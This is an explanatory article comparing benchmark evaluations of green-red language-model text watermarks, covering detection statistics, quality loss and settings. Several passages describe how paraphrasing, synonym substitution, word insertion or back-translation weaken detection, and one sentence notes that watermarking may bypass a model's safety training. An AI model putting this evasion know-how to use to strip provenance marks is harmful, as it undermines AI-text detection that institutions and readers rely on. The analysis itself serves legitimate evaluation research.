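# Comparative evaluations of green-red text watermarks: WaterBench, MarkMyWords and MarkLLM

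## How green-red watermarks work, and what a comparison must measure

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words that readers cannot see but a program with the right key can recognise. In a green-red watermark, the model uses words from a secret, constantly changing list more often than chance would predict, and the detector counts them. Anyone considering such a watermark will ask whether it makes the text worse, how much text the detector needs, and whether the mark survives editing.

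Three research groups compared watermarking schemes, and their results seem to conflict. In *WaterBench*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2023) found that every green-red scheme they tried seriously damaged the text. In *MarkMyWords*, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) found that the original scheme could mark ordinary prose with "no perceivable loss in quality". Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024) released *MarkLLM*, a toolkit covering nine schemes, and their own tests showed some loss of quality for all nine.

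### Watermarks in use today

The EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way, and they had until 2 December 2026 to make older models comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. Google marks text from its Gemini models with SynthID. When Google DeepMind (2024) extended SynthID to text, it warned that the system "isn't a silver bullet". Anthropic has marked the output of new Claude models since August 2026, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists marked models as far back as Claude Opus 3.

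Anthropic says in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that the mark has no practical effect on quality. It cites internal tests, without giving figures, and a Google DeepMind trial on live Gemini traffic in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference. It acknowledges that detection is harder in short passages, which contain too few word choices to carry much of a signal. Factual text offers even fewer choices, since only one word can correctly follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Code carries less of the mark for the same reason, although comments leave some room for it.

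None of this is evidence for green-red watermarks, because Claude does not use one. Anthropic describes its method as a version of SynthID-Text, which belongs to a family that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In that family, the key determines the random choice between candidate words and is meant to leave each word's probability unchanged, whereas a green-red watermark changes the probabilities. The two can still look alike to an outside tester. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) notes that SynthID-Text under a fixed key also favours certain words after a given context, and that a published test for green-red watermarks detects this on models the testers watermarked themselves. Even so, evidence about quality in one family does not apply to the other.

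### Marking a text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, intervene between the scores and the draw. Later work calls their scheme KGW, after its first three authors. In its keyed form, it runs as follows at every position:

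1. The model computes its logits from the text so far.
2. A hash function turns the secret key and the preceding token, or the last few tokens, into a random-looking number.
3. That number seeds a random generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list takes a share γ (gamma) of all tokens, often a half or a quarter.
4. The program adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token.
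5. The model converts the altered logits into probabilities and draws the next token.

The next position has a new preceding token and therefore a new split, so a word that was green in one sentence may well be red in the next.

How hard δ pushes follows from the way logits become probabilities. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so adding δ multiplies the weight of every green token by e^δ. If the green tokens together held probability P before the change, afterwards they hold

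P′ = e^δ · P / (e^δ · P + 1 − P).

The watermark multiplies the odds of drawing a green token by e^δ. The table shows the effect in two cases at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unscaled. In the first, green tokens start with only 10% of the probability. In the second, the model assigns 99% of the probability to a single right word, which is on the red list.

| δ | Factor e^δ | Green probability, from 10% | Probability of the right word, from 99%, if red |
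|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 12 | 58% | 89% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% | 40% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 0.4% |

The last column matters most for quality. Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed the scheme so that the model would still choose a near-certain word whichever list it was on, and the watermark would affect only places where several words would do. That holds at a δ of about 2. At 5, the model chooses the right word less than half the time when it is on the red list, and at 10 almost never. In the benchmarks, Piet and colleagues settled on 2.5 and 5, while Tu and colleagues used 10 and above.

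The effect of δ can also depend on temperature. Sampling divides all logits by the temperature before drawing a token, and a temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Piet and colleagues add δ before that division, so at temperature 0.5 a δ of 2.5 multiplies the odds as much as a δ of 5 would at temperature 1.

### Finding the mark again

The detector has no need of the language model. With the key and the text it can rebuild the green list at each position and check whether the token there belongs to it. A text written without the key should contain about γT green tokens, where T is the number of tokens. The z-score measures how far the actual count lies above that, in standard deviations:

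z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.5, a text of 200 tokens would contain an average of 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If the detector counts 130, then z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24.

Whether a z-score is high enough to flag a text depends on how many false accusations one will accept. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts exceed by chance. Piet and colleagues accept a p-value of 0.02, which corresponds to a z of about 2.05 and flags 1 unmarked text in 50. If a university checked 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves, the looser threshold would flag around 200 of them, while z = 4 would most likely flag none.

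Detection requires far less text at the looser threshold. If 65% of tokens are green, as in the example above, the expected z reaches 2.05 at about 47 tokens but doesn't reach 4 until about 178. Two studies could therefore report very different detection lengths for the same watermark only because they used different thresholds.

The formula treats each token as independent evidence, so a human text that repeats a phrase with a green word in it can get a high score. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase once. The formula is also unreliable on very short texts. With γ = 0.1, two green tokens in a row give z = 4.24, although the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 100. Piet and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the exact probability of each green count.

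Detection depends on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. If green and red tokens were equally probable at every position before δ is added, δ = 2 would yield 176 green tokens out of 200. Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted 159.5 on average with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, because at many positions one token is so probable that adding δ changes little. That average is still far above the threshold, and the test detected 98.4% of marked texts. Most of the texts it missed had low entropy, typically because the model was repeating memorised text or filling in a template such as a list of dates and times. The test detected all the marked texts in the three-quarters with the highest entropy.

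### Variants and rivals

The benchmarks cover several watermarks related to KGW but name them differently. WaterBench calls KGW itself the "soft watermark", and MarkMyWords calls it "distribution-shift".

The hard watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues offer as a proof of concept, bans red tokens, as if δ were infinite. It is easy to detect, but the model cannot write "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" is red. Unigram, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the same green list at every position. Changing a word therefore doesn't affect the lists for neighbouring words, which makes the watermark more robust to edits, but a fixed list is also easier to work out from word counts. KGW-v2, a revision from later in 2023, adds other ways to hash the context and, according to Tu and colleagues, also changes how the detector computes its z-score.

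Pan and colleagues divide watermarking schemes into those that modify the logits, as green-red watermarks do, and those that change how tokens are sampled, as their rivals do. The exponential scheme of Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner, one of the rivals, hashes the preceding tokens to give every candidate token a pseudorandom number, then picks the candidate with the best combined score for number and probability. Over many keys, each token is picked as often as the unmarked model would have picked it. With one key, however, the same prompt always produces the same text, so Piet and colleagues turn the watermark off at random for about 5% of tokens.

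A watermarking scheme is unbiased if it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over keys. Several methods achieve this, and *BiMark* (2025) even does so starting from the green-red split, with a coin flip to determine the green list. An unbiased scheme has a theoretical argument for its quality that KGW lacks. However, it can't strengthen the watermark when the model is nearly certain of its next word, so the detector may find little signal in those passages.

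### Why a comparison must hold something fixed

KGW can do well on almost any single measure, given suitable settings. A higher δ produces more green tokens, so the watermark can be detected in shorter text and after some editing, but the wording suffers. A smaller γ makes each green token stronger evidence of a watermark, but leaves the model fewer favoured words to choose from.

Editing shows how closely the three measures depend on each other. Suppose somebody without the key replaces 40 well-spaced tokens in the earlier text, which had 130 green tokens out of 200. Each new token has a 50% chance of being green. It also changes the green list for the next token, so 80 positions fall back to chance. The expected green count drops to 118 and z to about 2.5. The detector now misses the watermark at a threshold of z = 4 but still finds it at p = 0.02. A higher δ would have kept the text above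 both thresholds, with a greater risk to its quality. Basing the lists on more of the preceding tokens would protect the key better, but each edit would then disturb more positions.

The gain from a larger δ also depends on the length of the text. In 200-token tests with γ = 0.5 and a threshold of z = 4, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 76.7% of marked texts at δ = 1, 98.4% at δ = 2 and 99.6% at δ = 5. Raising δ from 2 to 5 added only 1.2 percentage points, but it could matter much more for a ten-token answer, so a benchmark full of short answers will lead to a higher δ than one of long stories. Studies also disagree about the best γ. Kirchenbauer and colleagues got their best trade-off between z-score and fluency at γ = 0.1, whereas Piet and colleagues found that any departure from 0.5 worsened quality, detection length and resistance to editing.

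A finding that scheme A produces better text than scheme B means little on its own, because A may have run at a weaker setting. To compare the schemes themselves, a study has to hold one measure fixed and compare the others. WaterBench tunes each scheme until the detector catches the same share of marked texts, then compares quality. MarkMyWords admits only settings that barely reduce quality, then measures how many tokens the detector needs. The published tests in MarkLLM fix neither detection nor quality and use one configuration per scheme, so a gap between two schemes may come from the settings.

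## WaterBench: text quality compared at equal detection rates

In WaterBench, Tu and colleagues tune each scheme until the detector catches about 95% of its marked texts, or about 70% in a second experiment, and then compare text quality. They call this detection rate the "watermarking strength", a term from image watermarking. They test the hard watermark, KGW, Unigram and KGW-v2 on two small chat models from 2023, Meta's Llama2-7B-chat and the Chinese model InternLM-7B.

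### Tasks and scores

Each model answered 2,405 prompts, 200 for each of eight tasks and 805 for a ninth. The tasks differ in prompt length and answer length.

| Group | Tasks | Average reference answer, in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, short answer | Facts about entities; concepts | 3; 2 | F1 |
| Short prompt, long answer | "Explain Like I'm Five" questions from Reddit; finance questions | 237; 251 | ROUGE-L |
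| Long prompt, short answer | Questions about several documents; code completion | 3; 9 | F1; edit similarity |
| Long prompt, long answer | Summaries of news; summaries of meetings | 261; 77 | ROUGE-L |
| Open-ended | Following instructions | 64 | GPT-4's preference |

F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, and extra words lower the score. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Edit similarity is higher when fewer changes are needed to turn one piece of code into the other. Instructions such as "write a recipe" have no single right answer, so GPT-4 compared two responses in random order, one of them from OpenAI's older text-davinci-003, and picked the one it preferred. The score for these instructions is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model won. The overall score is the unweighted average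 of all nine tasks.

### Results at the 95% level

All four watermarks cost Llama2 more than half of its overall score.

| Llama2-7B-chat | Unmarked | Hard | KGW | Unigram | KGW-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | 17.8 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| Long-form answers | 21.3 | 12.1 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 13.3 |
| Reasoning and code | 37.5 | 16.4 | 19.8 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| Summaries | 23.3 | 11.6 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 11.6 |
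| Instruction following | 54.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Overall | 28.3 | 10.1 | 10.7 | 9.1 | 11.2 |

In the instruction-following task, Llama2 beat text-davinci-003 in 54.7% of comparisons without a watermark and in about 1% or fewer with one. That task accounts for a third of KGW's fall in the overall score. InternLM's overall score also dropped, from 23.3 to between 6.2 and 8.9, and the larger Llama2-13B-chat's dropped from 26.7 to between 6.3 and 11.6.

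The sample answers break down into repetition. Asked how fast mining adds to the world's gold, Llama2 with KGW began a sentence and then wrote "In recent history" over and over. With Unigram, it kept repeating "Ghana supplies". Tu and colleagues suspect that the hash creates a loop in which a repeated phrase brings back the same preceding tokens, and therefore the same green lists, which make the phrase likely to appear again. The watermark may also make the token that ends the text less likely.

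Watermarking caused different errors in short answers. The model with KGW answered a true-or-false question with "Sure thing! here is answer according to information at True", and extra words lower the F1 score. In another sample, unwatermarked Llama2 declined to state a named person's nationality, while the Unigram version placed him in Hawaii. The reference answer was Japan. Tu and colleagues think the altered word choice may sometimes bypass a model's safety training.

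### Why the settings were so strong

For KGW on Llama2, the search for 95% detection ended at γ = 0.1 and δ = 10. With γ = 0.1, a word is red nine times out of ten, and with δ = 10, even a near-certain word almost never appears when it is red, so most sentences are damaged.

The search reached such a setting because the 95% applies to all texts pooled together, as the reported rates imply. Short factual answers make up 400 of the 2,405 texts, so a detector that caught all the other texts but none of these would reach only 83%. To reach 95%, it must detect the watermark in some answers that are only a few words long.

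Whether it can do so depends on γ. The best case for the detector is a text in which every token is green. The green count is then T, and the z-score formula reduces to

z = √T × √((1 − γ)/γ).

No text of T tokens can score higher, however large δ is. Detection at a threshold z\* therefore requires at least z\*² × γ/(1 − γ) tokens. The table gives this minimum for the settings that Tu and colleagues used on Llama2.

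| Scheme | 95% level: γ, δ, threshold | Minimum tokens | 70% level: γ, δ, threshold | Minimum tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.25, none, 4.3 | 7 | 0.75, none, 4.2 | 53 |
| KGW | 0.1, 10, 4.0 | 2 | 0.75, 15, 4.2 | 53 |
| Unigram | 0.1, 10, 4.2 | 2 | 0.65, 12.5, 4.0 | 30 |
| KGW-v2 | 0.25, 15, 4.1 | 6 | 0.75, 15, 3.8 | 44 |

At the 95% level, two green tokens are enough for KGW's detector to flag a text as watermarked. It wrongly flagged about 1% of the unmarked short answers, which is roughly how often two green tokens appear by chance.

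Long answers don't need such a strong watermark. With γ = 0.1, an all-green answer of 250 tokens has a z-score of 47, and the detection threshold is 4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected nearly all their 200-token texts with a δ of 2, although a chat model would probably need a higher δ because its next-word probabilities are usually more concentrated. Llama2's long answers lost much of their quality because the watermark was made strong enough to detect in short ones.

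For the 70% level, Tu and colleagues weakened the watermark by enlarging the green list but kept δ high, running KGW at γ = 0.75 and δ = 15. Only a quarter of tokens are red at each position, but a δ of 15 multiplies the odds against choosing one by about 3.3 million, which amounts to a ban. This made KGW in effect the hard watermark, and the two scored within two points of each other in every group. Neither detection level therefore tests KGW with the small bias toward green tokens that its inventors intended.

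The minimum lengths also explain why KGW detected none of the short factual answers at this level. It could not have detected any shorter than 53 tokens, and the printed samples stop after about 20 words. The hard watermark and KGW-v2 also detected none. Unigram, with its lower minimum of 30 tokens, detected 11.8%.

### One setting, two verdicts on quality

The "70%" is an average over groups with very different detection rates, and the loss of quality varies just as widely. These are the results for KGW on Llama2, all at γ = 0.75 and δ = 15:

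| Group | Detected | Unmarked score | Score with KGW | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | 0% | 17.8 | 13.8 | 22.6% |
| Long-form answers | 100% | 21.3 | 19.4 | 8.7% |
| Reasoning and code | 41.2% | 37.5 | 20.6 | 45.1% |
| Summaries | 92.0% | 23.3 | 20.2 | 13.3% |
| Instruction following | 95.4% | 54.7 | 19.0 | 65.2% |

KGW seems to barely harm text quality in the long-form row but to ruin it in the last row. The two rows use different prompts, so the tasks may account for part of the gap, but the scores also behave very differently.

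ROUGE-L is a rough measure of quality for these answers. Unmarked Llama2 scores only 21.3 out of 100 on long-form questions, because two good answers to the same question rarely use the same words. Some of the overlap comes from common words that almost any English text would contain. At the 95% level, KGW's long-form answers kept nearly half of the unmarked score, though some of them were little more than a repeated phrase. A ROUGE-L loss of 8.7% can therefore accompany a considerable loss of quality.

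GPT-4's preference can instead exaggerate the loss of quality, because GPT-4 has to choose one response and the win rate doesn't record how much better that response was. If a watermark made every answer slightly worse than its rival, the win rate could fall to zero. Losing 65% of the wins therefore does not mean that the text is 65% worse.

Tu and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against those of human readers. Three annotators each compared 100 responses from unmarked Llama2, and 100 from each of the four marked versions, with those of text-davinci-003, giving 1,500 votes in total. They preferred unmarked Llama2 in 50.3% of cases, close to GPT-4's 54.7%, and their votes on the marked versions were also similar to GPT-4's. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was above 0.6 between GPT-4 and every annotator and reached 0.83 with one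 of them. Between annotators, it was around 0.6. Human readers therefore also noticed the damage at the 70% level. They did not judge any texts from the 95% level, so the evidence for the near-total collapse there comes only from GPT-4's judgments, though the printed samples make it easy to believe.

### Is KGW-v2 the best of the four?

KGW-v2 had the highest overall score on both 7B models, and Tu and colleagues name it the best method for quality. Their appendix makes this doubtful, because KGW and KGW-v2 as they ran them choose the green list in the same way. The two differ only in the detector, and changing the detector cannot improve the writing. KGW-v2's detector looks for the stretch of text with the highest z-score.

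On Llama2, KGW-v2 ran at γ = 0.25 and δ = 15, while KGW ran at γ = 0.1 and δ = 10. The appendix also reports KGW at KGW-v2's settings. With those settings, KGW scores 11.0 overall, compared with 11.2 for KGW-v2. Its score on long-form answers rises from 9.9 to 13.0, compared with 13.3 for KGW-v2, so most of KGW-v2's apparent advantage on long answers came from the difference in settings.

KGW and KGW-v2 still differ on short answers. At the same γ and δ, KGW scores 4.7 on short factual answers and KGW-v2 scores 11.2, but on reasoning and code KGW scores 19.3 and KGW-v2 13.9. The two also differ on short answers with InternLM, where both use γ = 0.1 and δ = 10. Both score 7.6 on long-form answers there, but KGW-v2 scores about five points higher in each of the two short-answer groups.

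Luck with the key may explain this. Every prompt to Llama2 ends with the same marker, so KGW gives the first token of every answer the same green list. If "True" is red in that list, the model will hardly ever start an answer with it in any of the 200 concept questions. Another key could make "True" green. Over a long answer, such chance effects average out. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2025) show how much the key can matter in *WaterSearch*. The model had to pick the item most similar to Belgium from a list, and the correct answer was Lebanon. With ordinary KGW it answered "BL". When they tried four different seeds for the green lists, two produced "Lebanon" and two produced garbled words.

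The top-ranked watermark also changes from model to model, although Unigram is last or close to last on all of them. On Llama2-13B, the hard watermark came first with 11.6, ahead of KGW with 11.2 and KGW-v2 with 11.1. Lin and colleagues repeated the 95% procedure on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a later Chinese model, and added one more code task. KGW scored 17.6, the hard watermark 14.2, KGW-v2 14.0 and Unigram 12.6.

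### What the two levels leave out

Tu and colleagues also tested two unbiased schemes that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2023. Llama2's overall quality scores with these schemes were 27.9 and 29.1, close to its score of 28.3 without a watermark. The detector identified 54% and 65% of the watermarked texts, at a threshold that flags fewer than 1 unmarked text in 2,000. It detected at least 99% of the long-form answers but at most 3% of the short factual ones.

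This is a good result for longer texts. The better of the two unbiased schemes was detectable in 87.8% of the responses to instructions, with no drop in the win rate as judged by GPT-4, whereas KGW at the 70% level reached 95.4% but lost two-thirds of its wins. The thresholds differed, so the comparison is only rough. The win rate rose by almost nine points with both unbiased schemes. An unbiased watermark should not improve the text, so the win rate can evidently shift by that much for other reasons. KGW's fall of 36 points is much larger.

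In a test on long-form questions in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025), a green-red watermark with δ = 1 did not lower the quality score. But it was hard to detect, with a p-value of about 0.035, while a threshold of z = 4 requires about 0.00003. A user would want to know how quality and detectability change between this δ and the values of 10 or more in WaterBench.

Tu and colleagues acknowledge that a curve of quality against detection, drawn at a fixed false positive rate, would be a more accurate comparison, but say that computing costs ruled it out. In their main results, they report one combination of γ and δ for each scheme and level, though other combinations could reach the same detection rate.

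The lack of a condition on false positives matters most for Unigram. At the 95% level, its detector wrongly flagged 7.5% of the human-written long-form answers, while KGW's flagged none. With that many false positives, Unigram's detection is not really equal to that of the other schemes. Unigram's green list never changes, so if a few very common words are green, ordinary prose that uses them often will look watermarked.

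### Newer models and a successor benchmark

More recent models still need strong watermark settings if short answers have to be detectable. Lin and colleagues needed a δ of 12 with γ = 0.1 to bring KGW's detection rate to about 95% on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Instruction-following scores were 6.4, 16.9 and 4.0, respectively. The exact loss is unknown without scores for unwatermarked text from these models, but the largest model was no better protected than the smaller ones. Lin and colleagues suspect that strong models concentrate their probability on fewer tokens, which leaves fewer alternatives for a watermark to favor.

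WaterBench does not control for entropy. Its task groups differ in length, but length alone does not predict detection. With KGW at the 95% level on Llama2, the detector caught 98.5% of code completions but only 62% of answers to questions about several documents, though both are short. The document questions usually have one correct name or phrase as the answer, so the model has little freedom to choose its words.

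*EntroBench* (Qin, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compares eight watermarks on seven tasks at three levels of entropy. Like WaterBench, it tunes the schemes before comparing them, but it does so on an anchor dataset. No method performed consistently across the three levels, and the trade-off between detection and quality changed with both the task and the entropy. This supports the pattern in WaterBench's separate groups more than its overall averages, because the average effect of a watermark on quality depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

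Qin and colleagues also tested common user actions that aren't meant to remove the watermark, and found that they can weaken it substantially. WaterBench has no such test, since it runs its detector only on unedited answers. Lin and colleagues report how deliberate edits affect KGW detection on news passages. As the strength of the edits rose from 30% to 80%, detection fell from 97.5% to 84.3% with word insertion, and from 93.9% to 67.0% with synonym substitution. Results varied far more with automatic paraphrasing. The detector still caught 79.4% of the texts after paraphrasing with Pegasus, but only 10.3% after paraphrasing with Parrot.

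## MarkMyWords: detection length and tamper resistance compared at equal quality

Piet and colleagues reversed the WaterBench procedure by holding quality nearly fixed and comparing detection length. They published *Mark My Words* in December 2023 and revised it in October 2024. In the first version, they tested Llama 2 7B-chat and concluded that watermarks were good enough to deploy. In the revision, the source of the figures below, they added Mistral-7B-Instruct, called current techniques "nearly practical enough for real-world use" and warned that watermarks work poorly on code.

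### How the ranking works

The models wrote 296 long book reports, stories and fake news articles. Piet's group tested more than 1,200 combinations of scheme and setting this way, at temperatures from 0 to 1, and had another model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, rate the texts' quality.

The main comparison includes only combinations that lose no more than 1% of the quality rating and score above 0.2 for tamper resistance. Piet and colleagues rank these by "watermark size", the median number of tokens the detector needs to reach a p-value of 0.02, where smaller is better.

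These tasks suit a watermark. A story can continue in many equally good ways, so some green word usually fits, and the texts are long enough for a weak signal to add up. The ranking includes no tasks with answers of two or three words, which caused a lot of trouble in WaterBench.

The 1% limit is only as reliable as the judge's ratings. If ratings on a 100-point scale vary from text to text with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of 296 independent ratings has a standard error of about 0.8 points. A setting that truly lowers quality by two points could then occasionally pass the limit by chance, and with over 1,200 combinations tested, some probably did. Still, ratings measure how large a loss is, which the win rate in WaterBench does not.

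Quality and detection length are central to MarkMyWords' ranking, which includes the exponential scheme as well as KGW. *Watermark under Fire* (2024), a later study of robustness, therefore describes MarkMyWords too narrowly as mainly an evaluation of KGW's robustness, though the optimistic conclusion about practical use is based on KGW.

### Detection length

The table gives the watermark sizes for Llama 2.

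| Temperature | KGW, tokens | Exponential scheme, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 50 to 55 | Fails |
| 0.7 | 50 to 55 | 178.5 |
| 1 | 114.5 | 100 |

At temperature 0.7, which WaterBench also uses, detecting KGW takes two or three sentences of text, and detecting the exponential scheme takes more than three times as much. At temperature 1, the exponential scheme needs slightly less text than KGW.

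The exponential scheme works by steering the random draw that selects each token. At temperature 0 there is no draw, because the model always takes its top-scored token, and at low temperatures the draw nearly always selects the same token. KGW can change which token is selected even at temperature 0, because it alters the scores.

KGW needs more text for detection at temperature 1 than at lower temperatures, as an example with two candidate tokens shows. If the red token's logit is 1 higher than the green token's and δ is 2.5, the green token leads by 1.5 after the watermark adds δ. At temperature 0, the model always picks the green token. The odds in its favour are 148 to 1 at temperature 0.3 but only 4.5 to 1 at temperature 1, where the model still picks the red token about one time in five. If the red token had started 4 ahead, it would still lead by 1.5, and a low temperature would favour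 it just as strongly. At low temperatures, the watermark therefore nearly always changes the model's choice when the red token has a small lead and rarely does when the lead is large, which is good for both detection and quality.

MarkMyWords claims in its abstract that detection works "with fewer than 100 tokens". This is true of KGW at temperatures up to 0.7, but at temperature 1 KGW needs 114.5 tokens. These figures are medians, so half the texts need more tokens than stated, and catching 95% of texts would require longer ones.

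The way size is counted also makes the published figure smaller. The detector in effect tests the first token, then the first two, then the first three and so on, and the size is the number of tokens at which it first succeeds. Each test is another chance for unmarked text to pass by accident. With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text can first pass at six tokens, if all six happen to be green, which has a probability of 1.6%. Its next chances come at nine tokens, if eight are green, and at 12 and 15. By the fifteenth token, the probability that it has passed at least once is 4.1%, about twice the nominal 2%, and it keeps rising. A detector that tests each text once, at its full length, keeps to 2%, but it would need somewhat more tokens than the published sizes suggest.

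A stricter threshold has an even larger effect on the length needed. Moving from p = 0.02 to z = 4 multiplies it by about 3.8, so KGW's 50 to 55 tokens become roughly 190 to 210, and its 114.5 tokens become about 440. A school essay is long enough for this, but a product review or social media post will often be too short.

### Tamper resistance

An edit threatens a watermark only if the text is still worth using afterwards. For each kind of edit, Piet and colleagues record how much of the text's quality rating and how much of the detection remain. An edit that leaves 20% of the detection reveals a serious weakness if the text keeps 95% of its quality, but is of little use to an attacker if the text keeps only 30%. The score R combines these pairs into a number between 0 and 1, which is high when removing the watermark also spoils the text.

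The headline ranking uses R only to decide which schemes qualify, so a scheme with an R of 0.25 and a size of 50 tokens ranks above one with an R of 0.6 and a size of 60 tokens, although many users would prefer the second. The claim of "good tamper resistance" covers only simple perturbations, because R excludes paraphrasing.

Paraphrasing is the more realistic threat, since anyone can ask a second model to reword a text. When GPT-3.5 did so, it removed the watermark about half the time, though *Mark My Words* gives the rate as 50% in one place and "at least 60%" in another. Either way, a student with a free chatbot has at least a 50% chance of escaping detection, even at the loose threshold.

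Rewording does so much damage because each changed token also disturbs the green list that follows it. Suppose 65% of a text's tokens are green and a paraphrase returns half the positions to chance. The share of green tokens drops to 57.5%, which halves the surplus over chance, so the detector needs four times as much text, about 187 tokens instead of 47. Paraphrased articles of a few pages may therefore still be detectable when paraphrased paragraphs are not. Machine translation into another language and back poses the same kind of threat, since the translation program picks new words without using the key.

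### Code and multiple-choice questions

Piet and colleagues also tested the watermark where the model has few good options for the next token. On APPS, a collection of programming problems with automatic tests, watermarking lowered the share of tests passed from 17.5% to 11%, and the detector recognised only 40% of the watermarked programs.

A watermark in code can be both harmful and hard to detect. Where only one token is correct, the model usually writes it even if it is red, so the watermark gives the detector no evidence. Occasionally the bias toward green tokens makes the model write a different one. That adds only one green token to the count, which hardly helps detection, but a single wrong variable name or bracket can make the whole program fail.

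The watermarked models also made more mistakes on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer may be one letter. If the right letter is red and the others are green, the model has to give it a probability above 92% for it to remain the likelier choice at δ = 2.5, and above 99.3% at δ = 5. The model may well be that sure on easy questions, but it won't be on hard ones.

Not every study has found this loss. *MarkTune* (2025), a study of watermarks built into a model's weights, reports negligible accuracy loss on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, for all the methods it compares. The difference could come from the strength of the bias or from how the test obtains the answer. For example, a biased draw has less influence over the final letter when the model reasons for a paragraph first than when it must give the letter at once.

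### Does a watermark have to be indistinguishable?

Some cryptographers and watermark designers want marked text to be statistically indistinguishable from unmarked text for anyone without the key. KGW fails this requirement by design, while the exponential scheme comes closer to meeting it.

Piet and colleagues argue that requiring watermarked text to be indistinguishable from unwatermarked text is too strict for prose. The main reason to want indistinguishable text is that it guarantees quality, but quality can be measured directly. If a judge finds no loss from a small shift in probabilities, the guarantee adds nothing the reader would notice. The exponential scheme, which provides this guarantee, also needs over three times as many tokens as KGW for detection at temperature 0.7, and it fails at lower temperatures.

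A shift in probabilities that would only swap one adjective for another in a story can break a program, so a guarantee of indistinguishability is valuable for code. An indistinguishable watermark would keep the pass rate the same, on average over keys, but would leave very little signal to detect.

The argument for prose is weakened by its assumption that Llama 3 8B's ratings reflect what a reader would notice. Because each text is rated separately, the ratings also cannot reveal changes that only show up across many texts, such as an overused phrase. And at temperature 1, the exponential scheme needs fewer tokens than KGW, so it no longer has a disadvantage in detection length.

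Secrecy is another reason to want indistinguishable text, since an attacker who can't tell whether a watermark is present will have trouble working out how to remove it. But schemes designed to preserve the model's probabilities may not keep the watermark secret in practice. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* presents statistical tests for the three most popular families of watermark, two of which focus on preserving the model's distribution. The tests need only a limited number of queries to the model and no key. A provider who picks KGW over one of the others therefore gives up less secrecy than the theory suggests.

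### The objection to WaterBench

Piet and colleagues rejected WaterBench's method. They argue that it requires detection in texts of under 10 tokens, which forces every scheme into settings that produce bad text. Neither group ran the other's settings on its own tasks, so we can only assess this objection by inferring from the settings that both published.

Piet and colleagues used a δ of 2.5 to 5 with γ = 0.5, whereas Tu and colleagues, at their 95% level, used a much larger δ of 10 to 15 and a much smaller γ of 0.1 to 0.25. Both differences harm the text, because a larger δ overrides tokens that the model gives a higher probability, and a smaller γ makes the model's most likely token red more often.

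The next table combines the two effects by showing how often the model outputs something other than its top token when it gives that token a probability of 95% or 99.9%. The calculation assumes temperature 1 and many alternatives, with green tokens holding a share γ of the remaining probability.

| Setting | Preferred token at 95% | Preferred token at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 5% | 0.1% |
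| MarkMyWords: γ = 0.5, δ = 2.5 | 14% | 0.4% |
| MarkMyWords: γ = 0.5, δ = 5 | 41% | 3.5% |
| WaterBench, 95% level: γ = 0.1, δ = 10 | 89% | 62% |
| WaterBench, 95% level: γ = 0.25, δ = 15 | 75% | 75% |
| WaterBench, 70% level: γ = 0.75, δ = 15 | 28% | 25% |

The right-hand column matters most because tokens at 99.9% have no acceptable substitute, like the second half of a name or the end of a long word. In a passage with 100 such tokens, the MarkMyWords settings would spoil between zero and four. The WaterBench settings at the 95% level would spoil more than 60, enough to ruin any text. The objection is therefore sound at that level, since the settings alone are enough to explain the collapse.

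It doesn't resolve the problem at the 70% level, where KGW could not flag very short texts at all and quality still suffered because Tu and colleagues kept δ at 15. Lowering δ instead of raising γ might have achieved a similar detection rate with better prose.

The left-hand column is less favorable to MarkMyWords. At δ = 5, when one word has a 95% probability before watermarking, the model picks a different word four times in ten. In a story, the replacement may be fine, and the judge will not mark it down, but in a factual answer it may be wrong.

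Different thresholds explain another part of the disagreement. If 80% of tokens are green and γ = 0.5, the detector needs 12 tokens to reach p = 0.02 but 45 to reach z = 4, the threshold Tu and colleagues started from. Even an all-green text needs six tokens at the looser threshold and, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out, 16 at z = 4. So γ = 0.5 could not work for WaterBench's shortest answers. The looser threshold would have helped, but many answers of two or three tokens would still have been undetectable.

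There is still a good case for including short answers, because people do ask chatbots for a name, a date or a line of code, and a provider who sets one γ and one δ for a model applies them to replies of every length. Piet and colleagues also found harm in programs and multiple-choice answers, but their headline ranking excludes those results. WaterBench is wrong, however, to generalize from short answers to long ones. A provider can leave a three-word answer unmarked, or accept that its watermark will be undetectable, and so has no reason to use a watermark strong enough to damage essays.

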